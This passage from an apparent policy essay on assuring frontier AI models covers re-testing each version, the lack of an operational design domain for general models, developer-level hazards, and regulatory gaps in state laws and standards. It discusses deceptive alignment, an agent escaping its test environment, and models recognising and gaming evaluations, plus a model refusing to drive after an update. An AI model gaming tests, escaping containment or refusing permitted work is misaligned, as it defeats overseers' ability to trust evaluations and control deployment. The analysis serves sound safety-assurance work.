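
### Re-examination at each version

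All three laws require a new transparency report when a developer releases a substantially modified version of a frontier model. In California and Illinois, a large developer's framework must also explain how it decides that a modification is substantial. The law already does more for this practice than for the others, but it doesn't require developers to state which earlier evidence still holds. Integrators need that statement to know which of their own tests to repeat.

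This is urgent for integrators because, as Lee and colleagues point out, companies often build on models whose owners update them without notice, which undermines the assumption that the assured configuration will stay the same. In the Corolla experiment, GPT-6 Astra often refused to drive when given prompts that had worked for GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer that tested both versions on a fixed set of equipment commands could have warned its customers about the refusals.

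Small changes also need attention because they can compound. If ten updates in a row each raise the refusal rate by 10%, the final rate is about 2.6 times the original (1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6), although no single update looks substantial. The developer can detect this by comparing each new version with the last one it fully assessed, as well as with the immediate predecessor.

### A model with no operational design domain

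UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800 both rely on a description of where the product will operate, called its operational design domain (ODD). A general model has no ODD because its users may ask it for a cake recipe or connect it to a crane, and its developer can't list every situation. This matters because the same behaviour can be harmless in one place and disastrous in another. Participants in a US National Science Foundation workshop agreed, according to the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), which gives the example of a robot that spills water in a laboratory or in the home of someone who needs care.

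One reply is to assure a model for classes of use. The Talk2Drive study offers a starting point for cars. In it, Feakins and colleagues sort applications of language models into four types: support tasks such as voice recognition for entertainment, help with hazard analysis before deployment, explaining or monitoring driving decisions in real time, and controlling the car. For the control class, a developer could measure refusals, response times and wrongly formatted answers once, and every integrator in the class could use the results. For hazard analysis, response time hardly matters because an engineer reads the output without time pressure, but the developer could measure how often the model overlooks a known hazard.

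The reply is partly right. A class specifies who or what will catch a mistake and how quickly, which determines what evidence is relevant, but it doesn't provide the error rate. Reading a police officer's hand signals and understanding the words "pull over" both belong to the control class, and a model may be excellent at one and poor at the other, so the integrator still has to test its own task. The classes also wouldn't cover a use that nobody foresaw, so the developer would have to state that it makes no claim outside the classes it has tested.

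### Hazards that begin with the developer

Some of the worst hazards don't depend on any one product. A criminal can use a chat service to plan an attack, or an agent might break out of the developer's own test environment before any customer has seen it. No integrator's safety case would cover these events. A defect in a model can also spread to every product built on it. The NSF workshop made a similar point about scale when it compared one bad driver with a whole fleet making the same mistake.

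Safety engineers can reply that the developer should write its own safety case, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* sketches one. Its top claim is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. It examines two hazards: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developer's aims. For each hazard, the argument covers controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. The sketch needs no ODD, because the claim concerns everything the developer does with the model. California and Illinois law already covers part of this by requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

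The risk calculation is harder to transfer. Engineers combine the probability of a harm with its severity, and Feakins and colleagues admit that the severity of human extinction would seem to be infinite. They turn to a British legal principle under which a company must reduce risk as low as reasonably practicable, but may stop when further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. If the harm is infinite, however, no finite effort is disproportionate, and the principle would forbid every release that carries any such risk. A fixed upper limit on the probability would avoid this problem, but UL 4600 does not help set one because it leaves that choice to the company.

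Trial results are a weaker guide to misuse than to accidental failure. The sign reader's failure rate is a fixed property of the model and the roads, so 3,000 clean trials are evidence about the next encounter. An attacker looks for failures the trials missed and tells others about them, so a measured rate can suddenly stop being useful. Partly for this reason, safety and security engineers have traditionally made separate cases. ISO/PAS 8800 leaves cybersecurity out of scope. Of the five practices, indicators and version checks help most with misuse, because they are based on the assumption that a claim can stop being true.

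### Models that recognise a test

McDermid and colleagues warn that a model may learn to "game" its evaluation. Recent models sometimes voice suspicion that they are being tested.

Suspecting a test is not the same as behaving differently because of it. But a developer that can't separate the two loses most of its statistical evidence. Suppose a model passes 3,000 trials without a failure, which would ordinarily support a failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000. If it suspected a test in 96% of them, and might have behaved well for that reason, only 120 trials count. The upper bound is then

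3/120 = 2.5%.

The developer would need 75,000 trials to support a rate of 1 in 1,000 again. This still assumes that the trials in which the model did not suspect a test are typical of real use.

The car industry has met a version of this problem. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected the official emissions test and reduced pollution during it. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring exhaust fumes on the road. Engineers wrote that software deliberately, whereas a model could learn to do something similar in training without anyone intending it, but the remedy is similar. Developers can compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in use, which makes indicators from real use more valuable than another round of tests. They can also build tests from recordings of real work, which are harder for the model to recognise as tests.

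The concern is weaker for the sign reader, because a small model that chooses one of four messages from a camera image has little opportunity to reason about who is watching. The concern is stronger for large models with some discretion over what they do. For example, GPT-6 Astra's willingness to drive the Corolla depended partly on how much the researchers told it about the physical stakes. A customer's product may well lack the cues present in the developer's tests.

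### Lessons from the gaps

The two standards also have a weakness that frontier AI assurance should avoid. Both place their requirements on the company that builds the product, so neither obliges the model provider to supply the evidence that only it has. Rules that bind only the provider have the opposite weakness. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) points out that a company that fine-tunes a model can improve its dangerous capabilities or damage its safety features, which can make rules on the original developer ineffective. One option it considers is imposing obligations directly on these companies. There are far more of them than frontier developers, so supervising them all would be difficult. A shared table of duties would at least show each side what it is relying on the other to do.

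State laws don't fill the gap, because California and Illinois apply theirs only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token, or fragment of text. A model the size of Alpamayo 2 Super, with 34 billion weights, would reach the threshold only after

10²⁶ / (6 × 34 × 10⁹) ≈ 490 trillion tokens,

far more than developers have usually reported for such models. The VLMs that fit in a car are therefore likely to escape these laws altogether. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, questions whether training compute is a sufficient or even a necessary measure of a model's risk. For products like the sign reader, it plainly isn't a good one.

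Lists in a standard also become outdated. ISO/PAS 8800 covers transfer learning in a short entry in an informative annex, and the third edition of UL 4600 predates most VLMs in vehicles. California and Illinois partly address this problem by requiring large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year. A standard for general models could combine the two approaches by requiring developers to answer every item on a list and having a separate committee revise the list each year. A permanent list would be a mistake, since several of the sample prompts above would have meant little to a developer in 2020.

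Confidentiality is harder to fix. A company can conform to UL 4600 without showing its safety case to any customer, so a carmaker that bought a model on those terms would have to trust the developer's claims. Illinois has gone furthest towards a solution. From 2028, a large developer must give an independent auditor access to unredacted documents, then publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer, a stricter rule than UL 4600's, which lets an assessor work for the company. New York dropped third-party audits from its final law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

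The Illinois audit still wouldn't give a carmaker what it needs, because the auditor determines whether the developer has complied with the act, not whether a particular claim about the model is true. The developer may also redact trade secrets from the published copy. Lee and colleagues propose a registry of verified safety cases that would let oversight bodies compare the cases and trace changes. An integrator would benefit more if the auditor could also confirm individual statements, such as the developer's report of 31 refusals in 10,000 requests. The auditor could do that without revealing the requests, the training data or anything else the developer has good reason to keep private.
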